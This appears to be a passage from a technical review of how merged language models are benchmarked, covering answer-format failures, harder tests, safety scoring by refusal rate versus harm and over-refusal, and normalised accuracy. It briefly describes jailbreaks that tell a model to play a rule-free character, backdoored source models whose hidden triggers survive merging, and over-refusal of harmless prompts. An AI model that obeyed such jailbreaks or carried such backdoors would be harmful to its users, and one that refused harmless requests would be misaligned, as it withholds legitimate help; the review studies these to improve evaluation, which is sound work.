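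BFCLv3 also has a floor, which depends on the base model. The Qwen3-4B specialists for other skills score about 30%, probably largely from questions where the right response is to make no call. Cai and colleagues report much lower scores for the corresponding Llama-3.2-3B specialists, from 4.1% for instruction following to 21.0% for mathematics. A merged model that scores 30% would therefore have kept a fair amount of tool skill if built on Llama, but perhaps none if built on Qwen3-4B.

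### When the format fails

Most of these tests require answers in a particular format. If merging disrupts that format, the score can fall even if the model still has the skill. For example, Cai and colleagues compared three Fisher merges of their Qwen3-4B specialists, each made with different settings, on two BFCLv3 questions. One asks for the properties of a triangle with sides 5, 4 and 3, and the other asks for the highest common factor of 36 and 24.

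| Merge's full BFCLv3 score | Triangle | Highest common factor |
|---|---|---|
| 57.9% | Correct call: pass | Correct call: pass |
| 45.1% | Correct call: pass | Right function and numbers, but the wrapper changes format partway: fail |
| 29.9% | Right function and sides named in text, but no readable call: fail | Right function and numbers, and even the answer, 12, but in the wrong wrapper: fail |

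The wrapper is the markup that shows the software where a function call begins and ends. In all three failures, the merged model chose the right function and arguments but still scored zero. The weakest merge scores about the same overall as specialists that never trained on tool use, so from the score alone it would appear to have lost the skill completely.

The zero is a fair measure of whether the model works, because software can't run a call it can't find, but it misrepresents what the model knows. This matters for repairs because a more tolerant parser or a few examples in the prompt might fix a bad wrapper, but would not help a model that chooses the wrong function. Two questions are too few to show how common such failures are, and Cai and colleagues don't report how many of the lost points are due to format.

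*Robust and Efficient Continual Model Merging via Global Singular Subspace Separation* (Shin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how extra text in an answer affects exact-match scores, using merged models that answer questions about images. On IconQA, some of these models picked the right option but added text after it, so they failed exact match. Ignoring the extra text raised accuracy by 6 to 13 points for most merging methods and by 24 points for one.

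Scores below chance are another warning sign. FusionEval's science test, GPQA Diamond, has four options per question, but the model has to write its answer. A model that picked an option at random every time should score about 25%. All six merges of the Llama-3.2-3B specialists scored below that, and the lowest scored 11.6%, so many of the weaker merges' responses probably contained no readable answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 6.1% in one language may have a similar cause.

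Format errors affect frontier models as well as merged and small ones. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested frontier models on linguistics puzzles and compared their answers with the correct ones line by line, so a model could lose credit for a whole set of answers by missing one line. Light clean-up of the responses raised one Claude Opus score from 61.0 to 75.1 and one GLM-5.2 score from 30.5 to 45.0. Scoring a merged model with both a strict parser and a more tolerant one would show how much of a loss is due to format.

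### Solved tests and harder ones

Frontier models have largely solved GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and MBPP, as well as the English versions of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. These tests no longer separate the best models, but they can still detect losses in the models of 2 to 9 billion parameters that merging papers mostly use. For example, the ten Gemma-2-2B pairs of Wang and colleagues scored between 53.1% and 59.1% on GSM8K, so their scores could still rise or fall.

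IFEval can show much larger losses than mathematics or coding benchmarks. Ramesh and colleagues merged MergeBench's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct specialists using AdaMerging, which tunes the merging coefficients to make the model more confident on unlabelled examples. The merged model scored 18.1% on IFEval, compared with 60.8% for the instruction-following specialist. On GSM8K it scored 84.0%, compared with the mathematics specialist's 82.1%, and on MBPP+ it scored one point below the coding specialist. The researchers suspect that the tuning made the model more confident in mistakes that the merge had introduced.

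GSM8K is already less informative at this size. The five ordinary merges in that experiment scored between 81.1% and 84.6%, so none fell more than a percentage point below the specialist. It is hard to tell from these scores whether the merges kept what the mathematics specialist learned or the problems were too easy to need it.

FusionEval uses harder tests for the same kinds of skill:

- **Mathematics:** the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American competition, with 30 problems each. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes marking simple and lucky guesses rare. Each model answers every problem 16 times, and the score is the average.
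- **Coding:** LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. FusionEval uses 279 from version 5 and 131 from version 6, with two and four attempts per problem. Programs still have to pass all the tests, and the score averages over the attempts.
- **Science:** the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with four responses to each.
- **Instruction following:** IFBench, with 300 prompts, alongside IFEval. It tests whether models can follow kinds of instruction that they are unlikely to have practised. The Qwen3-4B specialist scores 86.0% on IFEval but only 38.6% on IFBench.
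- **Tool use:** BFCLv3, which has no counterpart in MergeBench.

None of these replaces the translated tests. Frontier models have largely solved AIME and GPQA Diamond too, but small merged models have not. On AIME 2024, training-free merges of the Qwen3-4B specialists scored 39.8% to 69.0%, while the mathematics specialist scored 73.4%. The merges' scores varied far more than on GSM8K, though the base models and some merging methods differ.

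A test can also be too hard for the models being merged. On LiveCodeBench version 5, the Llama-3.2-3B coding specialist solves 21.8% of the problems and the TIES merge solves 3.9%. The merge has clearly lost most of the skill, but its score is so low that the test could hardly measure a further loss. For models of this size, an easier test such as HumanEval+ is still useful alongside the harder one.

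## How safety is scored, and what merging does to it

A model can fail on safety by helping with a dangerous request or by refusing a harmless one, which researchers call over-refusal. Merging can cause either failure, by weakening what one specialist model learned about refusing or by extending that habit to harmless requests. Most of the safety tests used on merged models measure refusal rate, the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. This is a good measure of whether a model helps with dangerous requests, but it reveals little about over-refusal.

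### MergeBench's four tests

| Test | Prompts listed | Kind of prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,730 | Harmful and harmless requests, some plain and some disguised | Refusal rate |
| HarmBench | 410 | Requests for harmful help | Refusal rate |
| DoAnythingNow | 15,140 | Jailbreaks collected online | Refusal rate |
| XSTest | 450 | 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones | Accuracy |

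A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's safety training. Those in DoAnythingNow typically tell the model to play a character who has no rules. XSTest is the only one of the four designed to catch over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests. The model gets a point for refusing an unsafe prompt or for answering a safe one such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a program.

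He and colleagues label the refusal metric RTA, for "refuse to answer", but their table of tests doesn't show which prompts count towards it. The table lists 1,730 prompts for WildGuardTest, which is about the size of the whole set, including its harmless requests. If those count, a model gains points by refusing them. For DoAnythingNow, the table lists 15,140 prompts, which matches the full collection from which the jailbreaks come, but only 1,405 of those are jailbreaks. No useful model would refuse most of the others, yet the best merge in MergeBench averages 94.5% over the four tests, so 15,140 is probably the size of the collection, not the number of prompts scored.

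The table doesn't describe how the software recognises a refusal either. One common method is to search the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This takes little compute but is unreliable, because it misses replies that politely change the subject and counts replies that apologise and then give the instructions anyway. The other common method is to have a second model read the reply. WildGuard, a classifier trained for this purpose by the team that made WildGuardTest, labels refusals and harmful responses separately. Refusal rates from papers that use different detectors are not directly comparable.

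### The score for refusing everything

The table gives the scores for four simple patterns of behaviour, assuming the three refusal tests contain only harmful prompts and all four tests count equally.

| Behaviour | Each refusal test | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 44.4% | 86.1% |
| Refuses 80% of harmful prompts and no harmless one | 80% | 91.1% | 82.8% |
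| Never refuses | 0% | 55.6% | 13.9% |

A model that refuses every prompt gets full marks on three of the four safety tests. On the fourth, XSTest, it scores 200 out of 450, because 200 of the prompts are unsafe. This model is useless, but it scores higher overall than one that answers every harmless question and refuses 80% of harmful ones.

A model that refused every prompt would score 86.1%, which is better than most real merges. MergeBench reports safety scores for 72 merged models (nine methods, counting both versions of Localize-and-Stitch, on eight base models), and only eight of them exceed that figure. The highest score is 94.5%, for the TIES merge of the Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct specialists. To reach that average, a model must score at least 78% on XSTest, which means handling at least 151 of the 250 safe prompts correctly. A model with the best safety score could therefore still refuse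 about 40% of XSTest's safe prompts. Publishing the XSTest results separately, split into safe and unsafe prompts, would show how many each model refuses.

### Replies that neither refuse nor help

A badly damaged merge may write nonsense, which is no use to someone who wants to make a weapon but isn't a refusal either. Its score therefore depends on how refusals are detected. A search for refusal phrases finds none, so the model gets 13.9% in the scheme above, the same as a model that answers every request. A classifier that counts any unhelpful reply as a refusal gives it 86.1%.

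Counting harmful replies instead of refusals can also mislead, because a broken model may produce none. In their work on task arithmetic, Ilharco and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 Large less toxic by training it to predict toxic text less well. The share of toxic outputs fell to zero, but the model also stopped producing language. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from about 16 to more than ten billion. A safety score therefore needs to be reported with a score for ordinary ability.

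Two separate rates make most of these cases easy to tell apart. The harm rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful reply, judged by the reply's content. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model declines. A model that refuses everything has a harm rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%. A model that writes nonsense also has a harm rate of 0%, but it scores poorly on mathematics and coding.

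### A merge of two safety specialists

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately. They fine-tuned two specialists from the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-1B. One learned to grade medical prompts by harmfulness on the four-level scale from the CARES dataset. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, one of the two datasets behind MergeBench's safety specialists. They then merged the two models, equally weighted, using four methods. One method, SLERP, moves between two models along an arc instead of a straight line, but here it gave almost the same result as plain averaging because the two models' weights pointed in nearly the same direction.

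| Model | Correct harm grade | Refuses jailbreaks | Refuses harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 7.1% |
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 26.2% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 19.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 19.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 25.7% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 27.1% |

DARE with TIES is the best merge by refusal rate alone, but it is also the worst on harmless prompts, refusing slightly more of them than the refusal specialist does. Plain averaging scores four points lower than DARE with TIES on jailbreak resistance, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts is eight points lower. Which of the two is better depends on the use, and refusal rate alone doesn't show this tradeoff.

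The grading specialist shows why refusals and harm should be measured separately. It refuses fewer than 1% of jailbreaks, so it ranks as the most dangerous model in the table if safety is scored by refusals. But it was trained to reply with a harm grade, and if it does so here, its replies contain nothing dangerous. It also gets a perfect score for answering harmless prompts, perhaps only because it graded them.

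The grading scores show that the merged models have clearly lost the grading behaviour. They don't show whether merging also destroyed the ability to recognise degrees of harm, as Choudhary and colleagues conclude it did. Random guessing among four grades would score about 25%, and the merges score 13% or less, so many of their replies probably contained no valid grade. A merged model that refuses a medical prompt instead of grading it gets no marks, even if it could have told how harmful the prompt was.

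They attribute the one-sided result to the size of the weight changes. The two task vectors are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they don't oppose each other overall. But the refusal specialist trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading specialist on about 9,000, and the refusal specialist's weight changes are four to five times as large as the grading specialist's in every layer. TIES chose the refusal specialist's direction for 73.5% of the weights on which the two disagreed.

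To test this, the researchers retrained the refusal specialist on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. Plain averaging, SLERP and TIES still scored no more than 10.5% on grading, so unequal data can't be the whole explanation for those methods. With DARE with TIES, however, the grading score rose to 20.0%, the highest of any merge, and refusal of jailbreaks fell to 29.2%. That refusal rate and the 7.6% rate for harmless prompts are almost exactly the base model's, so this merge seems to have lost most of what the refusal specialist learned. The smaller training set also produced a weaker refusal specialist (77.0% instead of 88.0%), so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the size of the weight changes from the effect of the strength of the skill. Choudhary and colleagues point out that rescaling the full-data task vectors to equal size before merging would separate the two.

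The experiment covers only one pair of specialists, built on a very small model. Still, when a safety specialist is merged, the resulting model can keep a high refusal rate but lose a finer safety skill, and only a test of that skill will reveal the loss.

### How much safety MergeBench's merges keep

MergeBench merges one safety specialist with four others, so the training of more specialists can interfere with refusals. The table shows the lowest and highest safety scores that He and colleagues report among the nine methods for each base model.

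| Base model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.4% (TIES) | 65.0% (dataless Localize-and-Stitch) |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 74.8% (DARE) | 83.6% (RegMean) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.4% (Fisher) | 71.7% (RegMean) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 80.0% (Consensus TA) | 94.5% (TIES) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.4% (DARE) | 79.3% (dataless Localize-and-Stitch) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.6% (Consensus TA) | 91.8% (Localize-and-Stitch) |
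| Gemma-2-9B | 68.1% (dataless Localize-and-Stitch) | 84.4% (RegMean) |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 62.4% (DARE) | 79.0% (dataless Localize-and-Stitch) |

(Dataless Localize-and-Stitch is the simpler variant that keeps the biggest changes. Consensus TA is task arithmetic restricted to weights that matter to at least two specialists.)

The choice of merging method matters far more for safety than for some other skills. On Llama-3.2-3B, the nine models' safety scores span 36 points, while their multilingual scores span less than two. No method is reliably safe. TIES, for example, gives the lowest safety score on Gemma-2-2B and the highest on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

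Merges built on instruction-tuned models are usually safer, and a likely reason is that they start from weights already trained to refuse. A merge built on a pretrained model has to get nearly all its refusals from one specialist. In the Llama-3.2-3B pool that Wang and colleagues tested, only the safety specialist refused most HarmBench prompts. Plain averaging of five models keeps only a fifth of each task vector, including the safety specialist's, and on that base model it scores 39.2% across the four safety tests.

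Gemma-2-9B is an exception. For six of the nine methods, the merge built on the pretrained version scores higher than the one built on the instruction-tuned version. The averages can't show whether the pretrained merges are safer or just refuse more requests of every kind.

### When one of the sources is unsafe

All of MergeBench's merges include a safety specialist. People who merge models from the internet often don't include one, and some of the models they use may be less safe than the base model. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so even a medical or mathematics specialist may refuse fewer harmful requests than the base model does.

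*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli et al., 2024) tested several popular merging methods on models that differed in how well they refused harmful requests. The merged models inherited unsafe behaviour along with expertise. Unsafe behaviour transfers the same way skills do. If a specialist was fine-tuned from a model that refuses harmful requests but no longer refuses them itself, its task vector contains the weight changes that undid the refusals, and merging adds those changes along with the rest. Methods that use only the size and sign of a change can't distinguish one that improves mathematics from one that removes a safeguard.

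Hammoud and colleagues' remedy was to treat safety as another skill to optimize during merging. They added synthetic safety examples to the data that some merging methods use to tune their coefficients, so that the tuning penalized merges that answered harmful requests.

Other work from the same year restored safety by adding a task vector for it. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* starts from Llama 3 specialists in medicine and finance that had lost some of their safety training. Its method, MergeAlign, combines a specialist's task vector with the task vector of a model trained to be safe. The merged models were substantially safer and lost little or nothing on medical and financial tests. In their 2026 survey, Song and Zheng describe a later method, SafeMERGE, that is similar but merges only selected layers. They also warn that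 subtracting the safety task vector from a safe model can make it unsafe.

*Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging methods didn't resolve the conflict between refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts. In Choudhary and colleagues' 2026 results, merges that refused more jailbreaks also refused more harmless prompts, which suggests that the standard methods still don't resolve it.

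A specialist can also lose refusals when merged with its own pretrained version, which people sometimes do to recover abilities that instruction tuning damaged. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their pretrained versions in varying proportions. As the pretrained share grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell to about the level of the pretrained models, roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, and for Qwen stayed between 60% and 62%.

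The measurements don't establish the paper's conclusion that such a blend is always at least as safe as the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. WMDP tests a model's knowledge, not whether the model will share it, and both versions of each model have much the same knowledge. A pretrained model only continues text, so a blend that follows instructions well but has lost some of its refusals could be more helpful to an attacker than either source.

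### When merging beats mixing the data

The most detailed evidence for merging comes from *Mix Data or Merge Models?* by Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024). They started from Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model that its makers hadn't optimised for safety, and worked in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. They trained one version on general data, one on safety data and one on a mixture with about 15% safety data. Then they merged the first two and compared the result with the third. They ran the whole experiment once with SFT and once with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one of them marked as preferred.

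GPT-4 judged whether each reply to a harmful prompt was harmful. It also compared the new model's replies to 200 general prompts with the original model's. In the table, a harm figure of −58% means the new model gave 42 harmful replies for every 100 from the original model. The win rate is the share of general prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the new model's reply.

| Model | Harm, SFT | Win rate, SFT | Harm, DPO | Win rate, DPO |
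|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | −41.4% | 70.0% | −39.2% | 70.7% |
| Mixed data | −56.6% | 67.4% | −54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only | −64.4% | 64.8% | −68.2% | 75.0% |
| Plain average | −49.1% | 76.0% | −48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP | −58.2% | 72.6% | −57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES | −45.2% | 74.9% | −65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE with TIES | −56.1% | 70.0% | −55.9% | 78.5% |

The paper's summary reports gains over data mixing of up to 8% in general performance and 10% in safety. These gains come from two different merges, each of which did worse than data mixing on the other measure. Plainly averaging the SFT models raised the win rate by 8.6 points but produced more harmful replies than data mixing did. TIES on the DPO models reduced harm by 10.4 points more than data mixing did but lowered the win rate by 7.4 points. Three of the eight merges beat data mixing on both measures: the two SLERP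 merges and DARE with TIES on the DPO models. Their safety gains were between one and three points.

Much of the drop in harmful replies also did not come from safety data. The version trained only on general data gave about 40% fewer than the original model.

GPT-4 judges harm by the content of the reply, which avoids the main weakness of a refusal rate. The study has no over-refusal test like XSTest, but the win rate on the 200 general prompts gives some protection, because a model that refused ordinary requests would lose comparisons.

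The averages hide large differences between languages. These are the harm figures for the SFT models:

| Model | English | Hindi | Arabic | French | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed data | −69.1% | −47.3% | −57.2% | −51.4% | −53.5% | −58.1% |
| SLERP merge | −64.4% | −65.1% | −55.7% | −56.4% | −51.4% | −56.1% |

The SLERP merge is safer on average than the model trained on mixed data because of its gains in Hindi and French. In the other four languages, it gave more harmful replies. The paper's text gives the Hindi gain as about 12 points, while this table implies 18, but Hindi gains most either way. Among the DPO models, English did worst, with plain averaging almost 25 points less safe than data mixing.

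Aakanksha and colleagues also merged models by language. They trained six models, each on general and safety data in one language, and combined them with TIES. The merged model reduced harm by up to 6.6 points more than a single model trained on all six languages together, and its win rate was 3.8 points higher. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models improved safety by about two more points and general performance by about six, so the languages interfered with one another to some extent.

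The order of merging and DPO also mattered. Merging the SFT models and then applying DPO cut harm by 61.2%, compared with 57.8% when each model went through DPO before merging. However, merging first gave a win rate of 74.0%, four points lower than merging last.

A 2025 paper by Yang, Jin and colleagues with the same main title, *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, extends the comparison beyond safety to the balance between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In MergeBench, He and colleagues cite it as a case where merging clearly helps, because a good mix of training data for such goals is hard to find. For the five skills MergeBench tests, however, they found that joint training usually gave better results than merging.

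### Why the findings seem to conflict

Hammoud and colleagues found that merging spreads unsafe behaviour, while Aakanksha and colleagues found that it can make a model safer than data mixing does. The results differ partly because the source models differed. Aakanksha and colleagues merged a model trained purely for safety with one that was already less harmful than the original model, so neither source was an unsafe specialist that would make the merged model less safe.

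The rest of the difference comes from the choice of baseline. Aakanksha and colleagues compare their merges with the model trained on mixed data. All eight merges are less safe, by 3 to 20 points, than the version trained only on safety data. Both studies therefore show that a merged model tends to be less safe than its safest source. Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternative to merging.

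Adding a language raises the same question in a harder form. *BYOL*, from Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab, builds models for Chichewa and Māori by adding two task vectors to a pretrained model:

merged weights = pretrained + α(instruction-tuned − pretrained) + β(language specialist − pretrained)

The first task vector carries the general model's instruction following and safety training, and the second carries the new language. The team removed toxic and harmful material from the specialist's pretraining text, but the specialist descends from the pretrained model, so it never received the general model's safety training. The stated aim is to add the language while preserving multilingual and safety behaviour. Whether a merge achieves this depends on α and β. English prompts alone can't show whether safety was preserved, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer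 it in Māori. MergeBench can't detect such a gap because its safety tests are in English.

Some unsafe source models would pass all the tests described here. In their survey of model fusion, Cai and colleagues list attacks in which someone publishes a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The backdoor can survive merging, and a refusal test without the trigger won't reveal it. Other attacks use a malicious source model to make the merged model leak private information. They therefore recommend screening the source models, recording where each one came from, and testing the merged model for safety.

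## Normalised accuracy against the fine-tuned specialist

A score of 50% means different things on different benchmarks. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it would be respectable on the competition problems of MATH and poor on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. To compare how much of each skill a merged model has kept, researchers usually divide its score by the score of the specialist trained for that skill:

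normalised accuracy = merged model's score / specialist's score

With n skills, they average the n ratios:

average normalised accuracy = (merged₁/specialist₁ + … + mergedₙ/specialistₙ) / n

Ilharco and colleagues introduced the measure to account for differences in difficulty among their eight image-classification tasks. In MergeBench, He and colleagues give the same reason for using it. Each specialist scores 100% on its own task by definition, so a set of separate specialists always averages 100%.

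Researchers also use the ratio to choose between merged models. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tried 21 merging coefficients from 0 to 1 and kept the one with the highest average normalised accuracy on held-out data. The specialists' scores can therefore affect which merged model a paper reports, as well as how good that model looks.

Dividing by the specialist's score gives more weight to skills on which the specialist scores low. One more percentage point for the merged model raises its normalised accuracy by 1.25 points if the specialist scores 80%, and by 5 points if the specialist scores 20%. This correction is sensible when the specialist scored low because the test is hard, but it makes the merged model look better than it is when the specialist scored low because its training went badly.

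### Five specialists in one model

Wang and colleagues published enough scores for a full worked example. They used task arithmetic to merge five Llama-3.1-8B specialists, one for each MergeBench category, and tested both the merged model and every specialist on the same ten benchmarks. The numbering in the paper's text doesn't match the scores, so the specialists have to be identified by their scores, as with the Llama-3.2-3B results. The three multilingual tests appear to be the translated versions, since the paper averages the same three columns into a multilingual score for the smaller model.

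| Category | Benchmark | Specialist | Merged model | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 83.5% | 67.9% | 81% |
| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 46.8% | 27.2% | 58% |
| Coding | HumanEval+ | 54.3% | 42.1% | 78% |
| Coding | MBPP+ | 55.8% | 56.9% | 102% |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 54.5% | 25.1% | 46% |
| Multilingual | Translated MMLU | 54.0% | 52.8% | 98% |
| Multilingual | Translated ARC | 43.2% | 40.8% | 94% |
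| Multilingual | Translated HellaSwag | 49.6% | 50.5% | 102% |
| Safety | HarmBench (refusals) | 81.6% | 42.8% | 52% |
| Safety | WildGuardTest (refusals) | 77.2% | 61.4% | 80% |

The ten ratios average 79%. Averaging within each category first gives 70% for mathematics, 90% for coding, 46% for instruction following, 98% for multilingual tests and 66% for safety, and the mean of these five is 74%. The 74% is lower than the 79% mainly because the multilingual tests, where the merge does best, make up three of the ten benchmarks but only one of the five categories. Averaging the two raw mathematics scores before dividing would raise the mathematics figure from 70% to 73%, because the higher GSM8K scores would then count for more.

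For safety, the result also depends on whether the score counts successes or failures. In these data, the HarmBench refusal rate is 100% minus the share of attacks that succeed. The merged model keeps 52% of the safety specialist's refusal rate, a loss of about half. In the same replies, attacks succeed 57.2% of the time against the merged model and 18.4% of the time against the specialist, or about three times as often. This increase in successful attacks is closer to what someone deploying the model needs to know.

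### Skills that look retained without their specialist

The merged model reaches 98% of the multilingual specialist's score on translated MMLU, but the four specialists for other skills, none of which trained on the multilingual data, already reach between 80% and 93%. On translated HellaSwag, they reach between 94% and almost 100%. On these tests, the ratio mostly measures ability that all five specialists share, presumably because they inherited it from the base model. Since a model can score well without multilingual training, the 98% doesn't by itself show that the merged model kept nearly everything the multilingual specialist had learned.

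Subtracting the 25% accuracy expected from guessing on MMLU only partly removes the floor. After the subtraction, the four other specialists still reach between 63% and 87% of the multilingual specialist's accuracy above chance. The rest of the floor is real knowledge, which no correction for guessing will remove.

A better check is to leave one specialist out of the merge. Wang and colleagues tested every merge of four of the five specialists, so each skill has a merge that lacks only the specialist for that skill. The table compares these merges with the merge of all five, again as a percentage of the specialist's score and averaged within each category.

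| Skill tested | Merge of all five | Merge without that skill's specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70% | 41% |
| Coding | 90% | 83% |
| Instruction following | 46% | 37% |
| Multilingual | 98% | 96% |
| Safety | 66% | 49% |
| Average | 74% | 61% |

The right-hand column averages 61% even though, in every row, the merged model contains no specialist for the skill tested. Of the 74% that the full merge appears to retain, only about 13 points depend on having the right specialist in the merge. In mathematics the specialist's presence is worth 29 points, and in safety 17. In the multilingual tests it is worth two. (The comparison is slightly rough, because the paper's set-up keeps the sum of the merging coefficients fixed, so removing one specialist gives the other four more weight.)

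The lowest ratios look even worse when the merged model is compared with specialists trained on other skills. Its 25.1% on IFEval is 46% of the instruction-following specialist's score, and the coding specialist scores 24.4% without any instruction-following training. On HarmBench, the merged model refuses 42.8% of requests, which is 52% of the safety specialist's rate, while the instruction-following specialist refuses 45.0% without any safety training. The 52% ratio could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the merged model kept about half of the safety training.

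High floors also complicate comparisons between skills. In FusionEval, Cai and colleagues found that several merges of their Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B specialists retained reasoning well. Most methods that don't further train the merged model to imitate its sources retained tool use least. Some of this difference probably comes from the floors. In the Qwen3-4B pool, the science specialist reaches 65% of the mathematics specialist's score on AIME 2024, while no other specialist exceeds 45% of the tool-use specialist's score on BFCLv3. Even if merging damaged both skills equally, mathematics would tend to have the higher normalised accuracy.

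### Scores above 100% and weak specialists

Normalised accuracy has no upper limit. In MergeBench, five of the nine methods average more than 100% on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, and Consensus TA has the highest average at 106.5%. On the other seven base models, no merge reaches 100%, and the best gets 98.6%.

The average may have reached 106.5% because training in one skill can improve another, or because some of the specialists were weak. Google had already trained this base model to follow instructions, and fine-tuning it again on a narrower dataset could have lowered some of its scores. A merged model usually moves only part of the way towards each specialist, so it could outscore a specialist that fine-tuning had damaged. The average can't show which explanation is right, but comparing each specialist with the base model would at least show whether fine-tuning had lowered any of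 their scores.

Wang and colleagues' Llama-3.2-3B pool has a clearly weak multilingual specialist, which scored slightly below the coding specialist on the translated tests. The merge of all five specialists averages 41.8% on those tests, so its normalised accuracy against the multilingual specialist is 102%.

Yang, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Orthogonal Model Merging*, report a merged model that outscores its specialists by a slightly larger margin. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately for science, common sense, social knowledge, coding and mathematics, using a method that rotates the model's weight matrices instead of adding to them. The merged model averages 46.25% over the five tests, while the specialists average 44.71%, each on its own test. They suggest that the specialists reinforced one another.

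The merge's whole advantage comes from two tests. It beats the specialist by 5.6 points on MATH-500 and by 5.3 points on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. On the other three tests it is 0.4 points ahead, 1.6 behind and 1.9 behind. The mathematics specialist was also easy to beat, since it solved 19.0% of the 500 problems, only six more than the base model, which solved 17.8%.

Weak specialists cause a further problem when a paper compares fine-tuning methods instead of merging methods. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) proposes training specialists by changing only selected weights, so that they merge with less interference. The paper divides each method's merged score by the score of the specialists trained with that method, so a method that produces weaker specialists has a lower score to match. The new method's normalised accuracy is 1.88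 to 4.65 points higher than the second-best method's. The same table gives absolute accuracies, so readers can check whether the merged models themselves are better.

Low specialist scores also magnify chance variation. On LiveCodeBench version 5, FusionEval's Llama-3.2-3B coding specialist scored 21.8% and the TIES merge scored 3.9%, which gives a normalised accuracy of 18%. If the merge had scored one percentage point higher or lower, its normalised accuracy would have been 22% or 13%. On GSM8K, where Wang and colleagues' specialist scores 83.5%, the same change would move normalised accuracy by 1.2 points. Chance variation in the specialist's own score also changes how much a benchmark counts in the average, though it can't change the order of merges on that benchmark, because they all have the same denominator.

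### Share of gain kept

A more direct way to deal with a high floor is to subtract it. The share of gain kept measures how much of the improvement from fine-tuning survives in the merged model:

share of gain kept = (merged score − base score) / (specialist score − base score)

A merged model scores 0% if it only matches the base model and 100% if it matches the specialist. Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025) published this formula as "normalized accuracy improvement" in *No Task Left Behind*. They point out that ordinary normalised accuracy doesn't account for how well the model did before fine-tuning.

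Marczak and colleagues used the measure to study why some image tasks keep more of the specialist's gain than others under task arithmetic. The angle between a specialist's task vector and the merged one had no clear relation to the share of gain kept, which gives little support to the idea that merging works because task vectors are nearly at right angles. The share correlated strongly (0.88) with how far a specialist's weight changes lie along the main directions of the combined change. Tasks that involve reading digits have similar weight changes and kept the most gain. Recognising car models, textures and scenes has less in common with the other tasks, and these three kept less.

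Wang and colleagues' table has no row for the base model, so the share can't be calculated from it. *Orthogonal Model Merging* reports all three scores for MergeBench's Llama-3.2-3B specialists. Its results for the TIES merge are below, with the two measures calculated from them.

| Category | Base model | Specialist | TIES merge | Normalised accuracy | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
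| Instruction following | 7.58% | 39.56% | 20.89% | 53% | 42% |
| Mathematics | 28.51% | 69.83% | 50.80% | 73% | 54% |
| Coding | 27.44% | 44.33% | 39.61% | 89% | 72% |
| Multilingual | 40.72% | 41.73% | 42.11% | 101% | 138% |
| Safety | 31.41% | 80.46% | 42.38% | 53% | 22% |

For mathematics, the merge gained 22.29 points over the base model and the specialist gained 41.32, so the merge achieved 54% of the specialist's gain (22.29 / 41.32).

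The merged model has a normalised accuracy of 53% on both instruction following and safety, but it kept 42% of the specialist's gain in instruction following and only 22% in safety. The base model scored only 7.58% on IFEval, so almost two-thirds of the merged model's score there was gained over the base model. On the safety tests, the base model scored 31.41%, and the merge added only 11 points, while the specialist added 49. Safety therefore lost the largest share of its gain, which a ranking by normalised accuracy would not show.

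The two measures are linked. If b is the base model's score divided by the specialist's, then:

normalised accuracy = b + (1 − b) × share of gain kept

The base model therefore has a normalised accuracy of b. In the table, b ranges from 19% for instruction following to 98% for the multilingual tests and averages 52%, so a merged model could average 52% without gaining anything from its specialists.

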